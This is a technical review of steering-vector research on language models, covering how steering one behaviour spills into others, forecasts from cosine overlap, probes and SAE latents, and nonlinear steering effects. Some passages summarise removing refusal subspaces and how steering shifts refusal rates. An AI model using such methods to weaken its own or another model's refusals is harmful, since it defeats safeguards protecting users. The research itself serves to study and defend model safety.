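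A similar pattern appears when people change a model's style with a prompt. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three models to adopt each of 12 styles, such as friendly, concise or expert, and had a judge compare the answers with neutral ones. The judge rated concise answers as more expert than neutral ones only 25.6% of the time, and as more helpful only 23.2% of the time. The styles also grouped by length, with "detailed", "outgoing" and "expert" in one group and "concise" and "efficient" in the other. These comparisons used no steering vectors, so the link between brevity and lower perceived expertise doesn't depend on how anyone extracted a direction. Hahm and colleagues similarly found that a prompt for one trained-in behaviour produced the behaviour paired with it in 45 to 56% of answers.

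Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost expertise by adding an "expert" steering vector to a Llama 3 8B model prompted to answer concisely. Its win rate for expertise rose from 28% to 66%, but its win rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 37%. If both behaviours depend mainly on how elaborate an answer is, it may be impossible to change one without changing the other.

The matrix contains more than the dominant pattern. Ong and colleagues put all the scored behaviours on a common scale and estimated the matrix's effective rank at 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for matrices with the same values in random positions. Effects on safety behaviours also depend on the model. The dominant pattern accounts for about 60% of the squared size of these effects in Qwen, but only about 40% in the two Gemma models.

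### Opposite effects in the two directions

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Effects also had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen).

These reversals are unlikely to be noise. Ong and colleagues retested each pair and required both effects to be significant in their observed directions. All 39 pairs passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen. When they selected reversed pairs using half the prompts, the other half confirmed 92 to 99% of them.

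Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same forecast for both effects in such a pair. When the true effects are +0.3 and −0.2, any nonzero forecast has the wrong sign for one of them. The forecast with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.05, which is off by 0.25 for each.

This argument applies to whitened cosine and every other symmetric measure, but it explains only part of why overlap predicts spillover so poorly. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, a perfect symmetric measure would still get one sign right in each reversed pair and both in the rest, which is 87 to 91% of all the signs. It could also predict effect sizes fairly well. The matrix of effects is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign when i and j are swapped. The antisymmetric part holds 35 to 41% of the total squared effect, so a symmetric measure could in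 principle account for the other 59 to 65%. That figure includes each behaviour's effect on itself, so the limit for side effects alone is somewhat lower, but probably still well above 23%.

Asymmetry also appears when researchers remove directions instead of adding them. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied five categories of request that models refuse, including deceptive requests and requests for copyrighted material. They represented each category by a two-dimensional subspace of activation space, removed one subspace at a time, and measured how the log-odds of refusing changed in the other categories. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests had a large effect on refusals of sexual content, while the reverse effect was small.

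Sharma and colleagues measured overlap by extending the squared cosine to subspaces. This measure's correlation with the size of the effect was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, which corresponds to 12% and 4% of the variation. Mistral-Small-24B followed a different trend. They also found that effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace was closer to the directions that track whether the model refuses or complies.

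In Ong and colleagues' data, the size of a side effect depends far more on which behaviour the judge is scoring than on which is being steered, although the previous result suggests that the steered behaviour is decisive. The scored behaviour alone explains 34 to 49% of the variance in side-effect size, and the steered behaviour alone explains 5 to 15%. The difference probably comes from the scoring. All five refusal categories are scored on the same choice between refusing and complying, so they should respond to much the same directions. Unit tests and empathy have little in common, and some behaviours have much more room to change than others.

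### How much of the spillover overlap explains

To test overlap on behaviours it hadn't been fitted to, Ong and colleagues held out one behaviour at a time. They fitted a straight line to all the pairs that didn't involve it,

Δ_ij ≈ β₀ + β₁ cos(v_i, v_j)

and used the line to predict both the effects of steering the held-out behaviour and the effects of other behaviours on it. After repeating this for every behaviour with a reliable steering direction, they computed the share of variance explained:

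R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

An R² of zero means that the cosines predict side effects no better than using the average side effect for every pair. The paper also tests several variants, including whitened cosine and a version that first removes the strongest component shared by all the steering directions.

| Similarity measure | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
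| Raw cosine | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Raw cosine, shared component removed | 5.6% | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| Whitened cosine, best setting | 21.5% | 23.2% | 17% |
| Whitened cosine, shared component removed | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| Cosine after mapping both directions to a later layer, best layer | 14.6% | 7.3% | 17.9% |

Even the 0.9% is better than chance, since none of 2,000 random rearrangements of the data did as well. But the best measure differs by model, and Ong and colleagues could identify it only after measuring the side effects. A developer who chose raw cosine in advance would explain 19% of the variance in Qwen and almost none in Gemma-3-12B. This falls well short of the claim by Pan and colleagues that the inner products between value directions "precisely" predict spillover.

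Removing the shared component from the raw directions raises the figure from 0.9% to 23.1% in Gemma-3-12B but lowers it from 19.4% to 2.9% in Qwen. This suggests that cosines predict side effects in Qwen mostly because they reflect how far each behaviour points along the shared axis. In Gemma-3-12B, the shared axis hides more specific overlaps that help predict side effects. Removing it before measuring overlap could therefore make a forecast much better or much worse, and there is no obvious way to tell which without steering the model.

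Overlap did not predict spillover in an earlier experiment on Gemma-3-4B, in which Ong and colleagues steered 26 behaviours, each at its own layer. The held-out R² for raw cosine was −2.2%, and mapping the directions to a common layer didn't help. Overlap may predict spillover only when all the edits are at the same layer, but this experiment also used fewer prompts, shorter answers and uncalibrated steering strengths, which may have contributed to the result.

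Ong and colleagues also grouped the behaviours twice, once by how similar their directions were and once by how similar their side effects were. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index was 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.05 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.20 in Qwen. Similarity between directions is therefore a poor guide to which behaviours have similar side effects, at least at the level of whole groups.

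The common safety check, a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction, did no better. Its correlation with the change in refusal was slightly negative in all three models (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11), when it should be positive if the check works, and the 95% confidence intervals rule out anything above 0.19. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. In five of six models, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected safety. Both results may be right, because Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused ordinary and borderline requests, not how well it resisted deliberate attacks.

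### A forecast from unsteered text

Cosine similarity leaves out the Jacobian and the readout direction in the first-order formula for spillover. Ong and colleagues' propagation forecast replaces the Jacobian with a matrix W and the readout direction with a probe r_j for each behaviour j, both fitted to unsteered answers. W maps the steering direction v_i to a later layer, and the forecast for behaviour j is the dot product ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩. Its sign predicts whether the behaviour will increase or decrease, and the sizes of the forecasts rank the side effects.

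This means the forecast effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a later layer, W turns A = (1, 0) into (1, −1.5) and B = (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, −0.1). If each trait's probe points the same way as its steering direction, the forecast is −0.6 for the effect of A on B and +0.6 for the effect of B on A.

Using a steering vector for the source and a probe for the target also has some independent support. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They tested a continuous range of directions between the difference of means and a classifier's direction that corrects for variation within each class, comparing them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The direction that detected a concept best was never the one that steered it best. In 59 of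 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

Ong and colleagues compared how well their forecast and cosine similarity ranked the side effects. In the "new source" test, they held out a steered behaviour and ranked its effects on the others. In the "new target" test, they held out a scored behaviour and ranked the effects that steering each of the others had on it. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

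| Method | Gemma-3-4B, new source | Gemma-3-4B, new target | Gemma-3-12B, new source | Gemma-3-12B, new target | Qwen2.5-7B, new source | Qwen2.5-7B, new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Steering direction and probe, without W | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Propagation forecast, ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
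| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The propagation forecast has a higher correlation than raw cosine in all six columns, and the difference is significant in five. It is significantly better than whitened cosine in four columns but has no advantage for new targets in the two Gemma models. Including W improves on the probe alone in every column, so accounting for the layers after the edit helps. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably. With all 67, the forecast's correlations fall to between 0.16 and 0.30.

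The forecast gets the sign right 68 to 78% of the time for the top tenth of its predicted effects, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine is almost as good, at 66 to 75% for its own top tenth. On matched sets of effects, the differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from zero. A large cosine is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of a side effect, as it was for nervousness and carelessness in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

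Neither method is good at finding the largest side effects. The propagation forecast's top tenth includes only 18 to 23% of the effects that are in the largest tenth, although it gets the sign right for at least 90% of those. Ranking behaviours by how much other edits change them works better. Of the five behaviours this ranks highest for a new edit, 42 to 54% have effects in the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34% for the propagation forecast. How much a behaviour changes depends largely on the behaviour itself, and a cosine contains no information about that.

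Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Ong and colleagues replaced Wv_i with the actual change in activations after steering, which removes any error in W, but the rank correlations were still only 0.27 to 0.45. They then kept the actual changes and fitted new readout directions to the measured side effects of the other steered behaviours. For held-out sources, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A linear readout can therefore predict side effects fairly well, but training a probe on ordinary text doesn't produce the right one. This method requires a measured matrix and steering the new behaviour, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that better readout directions would help more than a better model of the layers in between.

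### Copying the side effects of a similar behaviour

Overlap is much more useful once researchers have measured some side effects. They can then predict the effects of a new steering direction by copying the matrix row of the measured behaviour whose direction has the highest cosine with the new one. This gives a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for using the cosines themselves as predictions. For new targets, Ong and colleagues chose the closest behaviour by comparing probes, and copying gave correlations of 0.32 to 0.52.

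Copying works better because it relies on fewer assumptions. Suppose the new direction v_i has a cosine of c with a measured direction v_k, and both have length one. Then

v_i = c v_k + √(1 − c²) u

where u is a direction of length one perpendicular to v_k. If the model responds linearly, steering along v_i has c times the effects of steering along v_k, plus √(1 − c²) times the effects of steering along u. With c = 0.9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.44. This holds whatever the later layers do and however the model reads each behaviour, because the measured row already reflects both. The row also shows which behaviours move easily, and it can include opposite effects in the two directions. Using cos(v_i, v_j) as the prediction for behaviour j, by contrast, requires the later layers to pass the edit on unaltered and the model to read j along the direction that induces it.

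Copying succeeds even though the two groupings of behaviours match poorly, because it needs only one close neighbour for each new direction. A grouping also depends on the many moderate and small cosines, where u makes up most of the direction and can have any effect.

Some of copying's success probably comes from the elaboration pattern, since a neighbour's effects can indicate whether a new edit will make answers longer and more detailed or shorter and plainer. The average effect on each behaviour across all edits can't indicate this, and it reaches only 0.15 to 0.26 for new sources. Copying and the propagation forecast contain somewhat different information, and combining them improved on copying alone in all six tests, for example from 0.52 to 0.55 for new sources in Gemma-3-12B.

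The drawback is that the initial measurements took about 128,000 generations per model. Ong and colleagues could choose among about 50 measured behaviours in the same model. With only ten, the closest neighbour would usually be less similar to the new behaviour, so its side effects would be a worse guide to the new vector's. But if a developer plans to test many steering vectors on one model, the measurements would become more useful with each new vector.

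### Personality traits and model judges

Few of the 67 behaviours are personality traits. Empathy, humour and a taste for novelty come close, but most are narrower habits, such as citing sources or following a required format. Traits such as nervousness affect an answer in many ways at once, and their directions often have cosines between 0.3 and 0.75. If most of the cosines between narrow habits are smaller, overlap can explain less of their side effects. It might then explain more than 23% for a list of traits. Broad traits are also harder to score independently, so some of any improvement could come from the judge's general impression of an answer.

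All three matrices rely on a single judge model. A second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored a subset of answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's, but two language models may share the same mistakes. Agreement with human ratings was generally weaker. One of the researchers rated at least 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached Ong and colleagues' standard of 0.70: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies.

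Errors by the judge could make overlap look less useful than it is. The steering directions come from prompts that express or suppress a behaviour, but the side effects are measured as changes in the judge's scores for that behaviour. If the judge scores detailed answers too high on initiative, for example, a cosine could correctly predict the change in initiative but not the change in the score.

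## How later layers turn an edit into behaviour

The forecast by Ong and colleagues improved when it included the layers after the edit, but it used the same matrix for all text. In a real model, those layers respond to the same edit differently depending on what else is in the residual stream. Two perpendicular directions can therefore affect the same behaviour in one conversation and unrelated behaviours in another.

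### Two perpendicular inputs to one unit

Let x be an activation's position along trait A's direction and y its position along trait B's, and suppose that the two directions are perpendicular. A later layer contains a unit that computes

max(0, x + y − 1)

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a conversation with y = 1, pushing x from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output from 0 to 1, but with y = 0, the same push has no effect. If this unit makes answers more reckless, steering A will increase recklessness only in conversations that already show some of B, even though the cosine between A and B is zero.

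The unit connects the two traits because it reads the stream along (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both trait directions. Similarly, a unit that reads along the mean of the five orthogonalised Big Five vectors would respond equally to all of them.

An MLP neuron works similarly, although most have a smoother threshold. The fixed vector it adds to the stream can point along any trait direction, including one perpendicular to everything the neuron reads.

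### Risk-taking in questionnaires and in games

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of coupling in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to know whether steering that changes what a model says about its risk-taking also changes how much risk it takes. They extracted directions in nine ways, which fall into four families:

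- Task instructions tell the model to take or avoid risk in a particular game, for example by flipping as many cards as possible.
- Own choices use no description of risk. The researchers rank game boards by how many cards the model would turn over on average, then contrast the boards at the top with those at the bottom.
- Risk descriptions portray a person who seeks thrills or bets heavily, without mentioning the games.
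- Big Five profiles portray someone open and outgoing but low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. They never mention risk.

The two games come from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, how many times to pump a balloon. Each extra card or pump can earn more but risks a loss. One questionnaire was a Big Five inventory, scored for the personality profile that goes with risk-taking in people. The other, DOSPERT, contains direct questions about willingness to do risky things.

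Kocielnik and colleagues steered the same middle layers at the same strength in both settings. They measured the difference between positive and negative steering in standard deviations of that difference for random directions, and counted an effect only if it exceeded about 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction.

| Source of the direction | Median effect in the games | Median effect on the questionnaires |
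|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from trait descriptions, whether or not the descriptions mentioned risk, changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. The own-choice directions changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had only weak, inconsistent effects on self-report. Task instructions changed behaviour in 11 of 16 combinations and self-report in 24 of 32.

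Stronger steering didn't close the gap between the questionnaires and the games. Even at eight times the usual strength, the average effect of trait descriptions on the games stayed within the range of random directions. Steering may not be the cause of the gap, because the same descriptions also acted mainly on the questionnaires when the researchers put them in a system prompt.

The own-choice directions have large effects but generalise poorly. A direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it controls card-flipping or balloon-pumping rather than a general willingness to take risks. The trait descriptions may have failed because these models have no such general willingness in games.

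The directions built from task instructions depended heavily on wording. As a control, Kocielnik and colleagues built a direction by contrasting "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards, neither of which mentions risk. This control direction changed card-flipping more than the direction from a risk instruction did. In all four models, one of the two instruction-based directions was also closer to the control (cosines of 0.24 to 0.45) than to the other instruction-based direction (0.10 to 0.38). When the researchers removed twelve such surface directions from the steering vectors, those built from task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and those built from the models' own choices kept 74%.

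These results matter for any study that measures spillover with a questionnaire. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered with orthogonalised Big Five vectors and rated answers to personality-inventory items, so the side effects they found may be partly changes in how the model describes itself. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will act more carelessly would need to test its behaviour directly.

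### Removing a direction from the vector or from the model

In this experiment, overlap predicted fairly well which output a direction would change. Pairs of directions that changed the same output had an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher than pairs that changed different outputs. But the own-choice and task-instruction directions both changed play in the games while hardly overlapping, so Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether such directions depend on one another in later layers.

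Directions were removed in two places. Removing them from the steering vector before injection, as in the orthogonalisation experiments, tests whether the vector's effect depends on a component it shares with them. Removing them from the model's hidden state at every layer and token tests whether the model's answer depends on them at any point in the computation, including on components that later layers create.

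The thresholded unit shows how the two results can differ. Suppose y = 1 and steering pushes x from 0 to 1. Removing y from the steering vector (1, 0) changes nothing, because the vector has no component along y. Removing y from the hidden state makes the unit's output max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so steering no longer affects it.

The next table shows how much of each steering effect remained after the researchers removed other families of directions that move the same output.

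| Steering effect | Removed from the steering vector | Removed from the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, on behaviour | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices, on behaviour | 92% | 40% |
| Risk descriptions, on self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Big Five profiles, on self-report | 76% | 32% |

The effect of the behaviour vectors depends very little on what they share at the layer where they are injected, but much of it depends on directions they share in later layers. Cosine similarity at the edited layer does not measure this later dependence. The estimate for task instructions in the last column is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 34% to 87%.

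Removing directions from the hidden states can also damage the model's ability to answer, so a loss of effect needs a control. On the Big Five inventory, removing the same number of random directions did almost no damage. Removing the task-instruction directions reduced the effect of trait descriptions on self-report by 58 to 77%, but the changes those descriptions caused in the residual stream aligned with the removed directions hardly more than expected by chance. Removing these directions also changed unsteered answers to the inventory less than removing any other set did. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the effects reach the answer by a shared route but do not share content.

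The thresholded unit has the same pattern. Steering x never changes y, and the unsteered output is 0 with or without y, but steering x changes the output only when y is present. The result can therefore occur without hidden overlap, though this doesn't show that such units cause it in the real models.

Removing the twelve surface directions from the hidden states eliminated the effect of steering on self-report (the median share remaining was −11%), while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it. This result is hard to interpret because several of the surface directions represent rating formats or agreement with questionnaire items, and removing them also shifted unsteered answers. Steering may have stopped affecting self-report because the model could no longer turn its state into a rating properly.

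Removing a small overlap sometimes greatly weakened a vector's effect. In one case, a removal that shortened a task-instruction vector by 5% reduced its effect by 59%. The removed component was about 31% as long as the original vector, since √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. If the effect were linear, the model would have to respond more than four times as strongly to each unit of that component as to each unit of the rest. Two overlaps of 0.31 can therefore affect behaviour very differently, depending on how sensitive later layers are to the shared component.

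Pairwise comparisons can also miss a direction's dependence on several others together. Risk descriptions kept 72% of their effect on self-report when the researchers removed other self-report families from the vector one at a time, but only 7% when they removed them all at once.

Kocielnik and colleagues added a direction that moves behaviour to one that moves self-report. Behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the sign of the self-report direction, the model reported more risk while taking less, or the opposite, in 77% of cases. The two outputs failed to move in opposite directions more often when the behaviour direction already moved self-report on its own, which is spillover between nearly perpendicular directions.

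The researchers then removed the remaining overlap between the two groups of directions before adding them. This shortened the vectors by less than 1% and changed the share of contradictory outcomes by at most 1.9 percentage points. The behaviour directions kept about 80% of their side effect on self-report. The choice of behaviour direction made more difference. In Ministral, the researchers used two methods to extract a direction from the model's own choices in the card game. One gave a side effect of 6.5 units on the Big Five inventory and the contradictory outcome in 41% of cases, while the other gave 1.6 units and 85%. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining spillover may come from overlap with self-report directions they did not extract.

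The direction that represents a trait changes across layers, which helps explain why overlap at the edited layer carries so little information about what happens later. For most methods, the absolute cosine between a trait's directions two layers apart was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to that of random vectors. The edit's original change to the residual stream persists, but by then the model represents the same contrast mostly along another direction. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore computed cosines within each layer and then averaged them. Averaging the vectors over layers first gave values that differed by a factor of about eight.

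### One vector for four tasks

The strength of steering can matter as much as its direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

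These results contradict two common assumptions, which Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah. One is that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and the other is that adding vectors combines their features. The results also limit how well cosine similarity can predict spillover. A vector has a cosine of 1 with any positive multiple of itself, so if two of those multiples produce different behaviours, no measure of angle can distinguish them.

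A few thresholded units are enough to produce both effects. If s is the strength of steering, the combination

max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + max(0, s − 2)

equals 1 at s = 1 and 0 at every whole number from 2 up. The same combination with every threshold raised by 2 responds at s = 3 and not at s = 1. A model with both could perform one task at the lower strength and another at the higher one. For the sum of two vectors, let each of three units drive a task:

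| Steering | max(0, x − y) | max(0, y − x) | max(0, x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hewitt argues that there is no good reason to call a difference of means more natural than these vectors. The obvious objection is that gradient descent searched a space of thousands of dimensions for vectors with this strange property, whereas a difference of means just compares two sets of text. But averages of high-dimensional activations are also odd, and trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt says anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be truly linear.

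This argument is a good answer to the claim that directions in general are features. It is less convincing about ordinary trait vectors, because the counterexamples show that strongly nonlinear directions exist but not how common they are. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, difference-of-means vectors gave nearly linear responses as long as the text stayed coherent. A developer who uses them within that range therefore has evidence that a side effect is roughly proportional to steering strength. A developer who trains vectors by gradient descent or steers outside the tested range lacks that evidence.

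The coupling in the first example can occur even when the average response to steering is linear. Consider three prompts with y = 0, 1 and 2. As steering moves x from 0 to 1, the thresholded unit's average output over the prompts rises linearly, as (2x + 1)/3. But steering has no effect on the unit's output for the first prompt and its full effect for the other two. When the average response is linear, doubling a small edit doubles its side effects on average, but those side effects can still differ between conversations, and angles may not predict them.

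### When other concepts move

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how increasing the steering strength should affect concepts other than the target. The derivation uses a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words and each context contains only one concept. The model has learned its training data perfectly, and a linear map turns its representation of the context directly into scores for the next word.

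The steering vector is a difference of means between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. For each word z, let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after the first group of contexts minus its average after the second. Steering with strength α then gives z a probability proportional to

p(z) exp(α M(z))

where p(z) is its probability without steering. A word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, so most words become more likely at first and less likely later. Words outside the target concept reach their peak at a lower strength than words within it.

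Suppose that a model has three equally common concepts, sad, joyful and technical, with one word each. The next word matches the context with probability 80%, and each of the other two has 10%. We steer from sad to joyful in a sad context. M is then ln 8 for the joyful word, −ln 8 for the sad one and 0 for the technical one:

| α | Sad | Technical | Joyful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
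| 0.5 | 42.5% | 15% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 98.3% |

As steering gets stronger, the technical word's probability rises, returns to its starting value and then falls almost to zero, although steering never changes the word's score relative to the average of the other two. Its probability changes because the three probabilities must add up to 100%. An experimenter who compared only α = 0 and α = 1 would find no side effect, and one who stopped at α = 0.5 would get the sign of the effect wrong for stronger steering. The model's last step, which converts scores to probabilities, can therefore cause spillover into a concept unrelated to the steering vector.

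In general, the theory predicts that the target concept's probability rises along an S-shaped curve. A concept's probability falls throughout if all its words have a lower M than every other word. A concept whose M values are neither the highest nor the lowest, like the technical concept here, eventually loses all its probability. Park and colleagues had predicted that the probabilities of concepts other than the target would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this may hold in practice for concepts nearly perpendicular to the vector, while the probabilities of those entangled with the target can change. They add that a judge who reads sampled answers will miss changes among words too rare to appear in them.

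In tests on eleven language models, as the theory predicted, words related to the target mostly became more likely and then less likely with increasing steering strength. The target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. At some strengths, punctuation became the most likely output and the text broke down. The judge checked only for the target concept, so the curves don't test the prediction for other concepts.

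The simplified model has no later layers, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for real transformers under extreme steering. Rescaling the stream before each layer limits how much that layer can add to it. As the steering strength α grows, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the stream, and the scores for the next word come to depend only on the dot products between the rescaled vector and each word's output vector. With α = 200 and a vector for "evil", likely next words included "destruction", "terror" and "murderous", whatever the prompt. Directions alone then determine the output, but only at strengths where the prompt no longer affects it.

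### Directions that follow a belief without driving the answer

A probe can track a behaviour closely even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction to produce it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, told four models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labelled as true 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. Probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true shifted the same way, as if the persona had changed the models' beliefs, which had then changed their answers.

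Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13%. The reading of a probe at the position where the model produces its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for 1 to 18% of the effect. The persona seems to change the probe's reading and the answer through largely separate routes.

Ghosh is confident about the effect in these four model families but less so about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Removing a direction can also fail to reveal its influence, because if a model has several routes to the same answer, blocking one may change little even if that route would work alone. Kocielnik and colleagues found several nearly independent directions for the same behaviour, which makes this plausible. Adding the truth direction and checking whether the answers change would help distinguish a direction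 with no influence from one that other routes can replace.

The opposite mismatch may be common too. A vector can apparently steer towards a concept without containing much of the direction that a separate method associates with it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and looked for the matching directions in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The matching direction was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, although the autoencoder may have labelled its directions badly.

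Both mismatches affect forecasts that rely on probes. Ghosh's results suggest that a steering vector can shift a truth probe while leaving most of the model's factual answers unchanged. This may also partly explain why readout directions fitted to measured side effects worked so much better for Ong and colleagues than probes fitted to ordinary text. Finding which directions change a behaviour requires an intervention, because text only shows which ones accompany it.

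## Shared sparse-autoencoder latents as a finer predictor

The cosine between two trait directions reduces everything they share to one number. Splitting each direction into smaller parts, usually with a sparse autoencoder, would show which parts the two traits share, and those parts might predict side effects that the cosine does not. Several teams have used sparse autoencoders to steer personality traits and values, but none appears to have tested whether shared parts predict spillover from one trait to another.

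### From activations to latents

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to copy the activations at one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, z, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and latent k has a fixed direction d_k. There are many more latents than dimensions, such as 32,768 latents for the 4,096 dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training keeps most latents at zero on any given token, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm or legal language. The original motivation was superposition, but a dictionary of recognisable parts could be useful however common superposition turns out to be.

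Breaking up trait directions by passing them through the encoder would make many unrelated traits seem to share latents. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024), Mayne, Yang and Mahdi tried this method on a direction for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected) in Gemma 2 2B. Four of the direction's five most active latents were also among the top five for a vector of zeros. A trait direction is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's offsets, b_enc, determined most of the result. Scaling the direction up did not help, because the subtraction that produces a trait direction removes default components that every activation contains.

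The ReLU is also a problem because it never outputs a negative number. Of the latents that fired on the corrigibility prompts, 51% fired more strongly on the prompts without the trait. Their coefficients should be negative, but the encoder sets them to zero.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards, although they did not test this:

x_k = (mean of z_k with the trait) − (mean of z_k without it)

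The trait direction is then

v = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_m d_m + e

where e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The encoding has to come before the averaging. Suppose that a latent's value before the ReLU is 4 on a fifth of the answers and −2 on the rest. Encoding each answer separately gives an average of 0.8. Averaging first gives −0.8, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the latent disappears.

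### Two measures of latent overlap

Let A and B be the sets of latents with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign, for two traits. The simplest measure is the share of common latents, also known as the Jaccard index:

share = (number of latents in both sets) / (number in at least one)

A weighted version uses the coefficients, x for one trait and y for the other:

weighted overlap = Σ min(|x_k|, |y_k|) / Σ max(|x_k|, |y_k|)

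If the coefficients on three latents are (3, 1, 0) for one trait and (3, 0, 1) for the other, the share is 1/3 but the weighted overlap is 3/5, because the shared latent has the largest coefficient for both traits.

These measures can reveal overlap that a cosine hides. Suppose that latent a stands for bluntness and latent b for warmth, with directions of equal length. A candid friend might be a + b and a harsh critic a − b. The dot product is

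(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|² = 0

so the cosine is 0, although both characters consist of the same two latents and both overlap measures equal 1. Steering towards the candid friend makes the model blunter and warmer. A judge who recognises a harsh critic mainly by bluntness will give a higher score for that too. Steering towards the harsh critic makes the model blunter and colder, and a judge who recognises a candid friend mainly by warmth will give a lower score. The cosine predicts neither side effect.

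Latent overlap doesn't predict their signs either. Both measures ignore the signs of the coefficients, and both are symmetric, so the opposite effects that Ong and colleagues found in 18 to 26% of pairs remain out of reach. To predict those, one would need to know how each latent affects each trait. If g_kj is the change in trait j from a small unit step along latent k, then, leaving out e,

change in trait j ≈ α (x₁g₁j + x₂g₂j + … + x_m g_mj)

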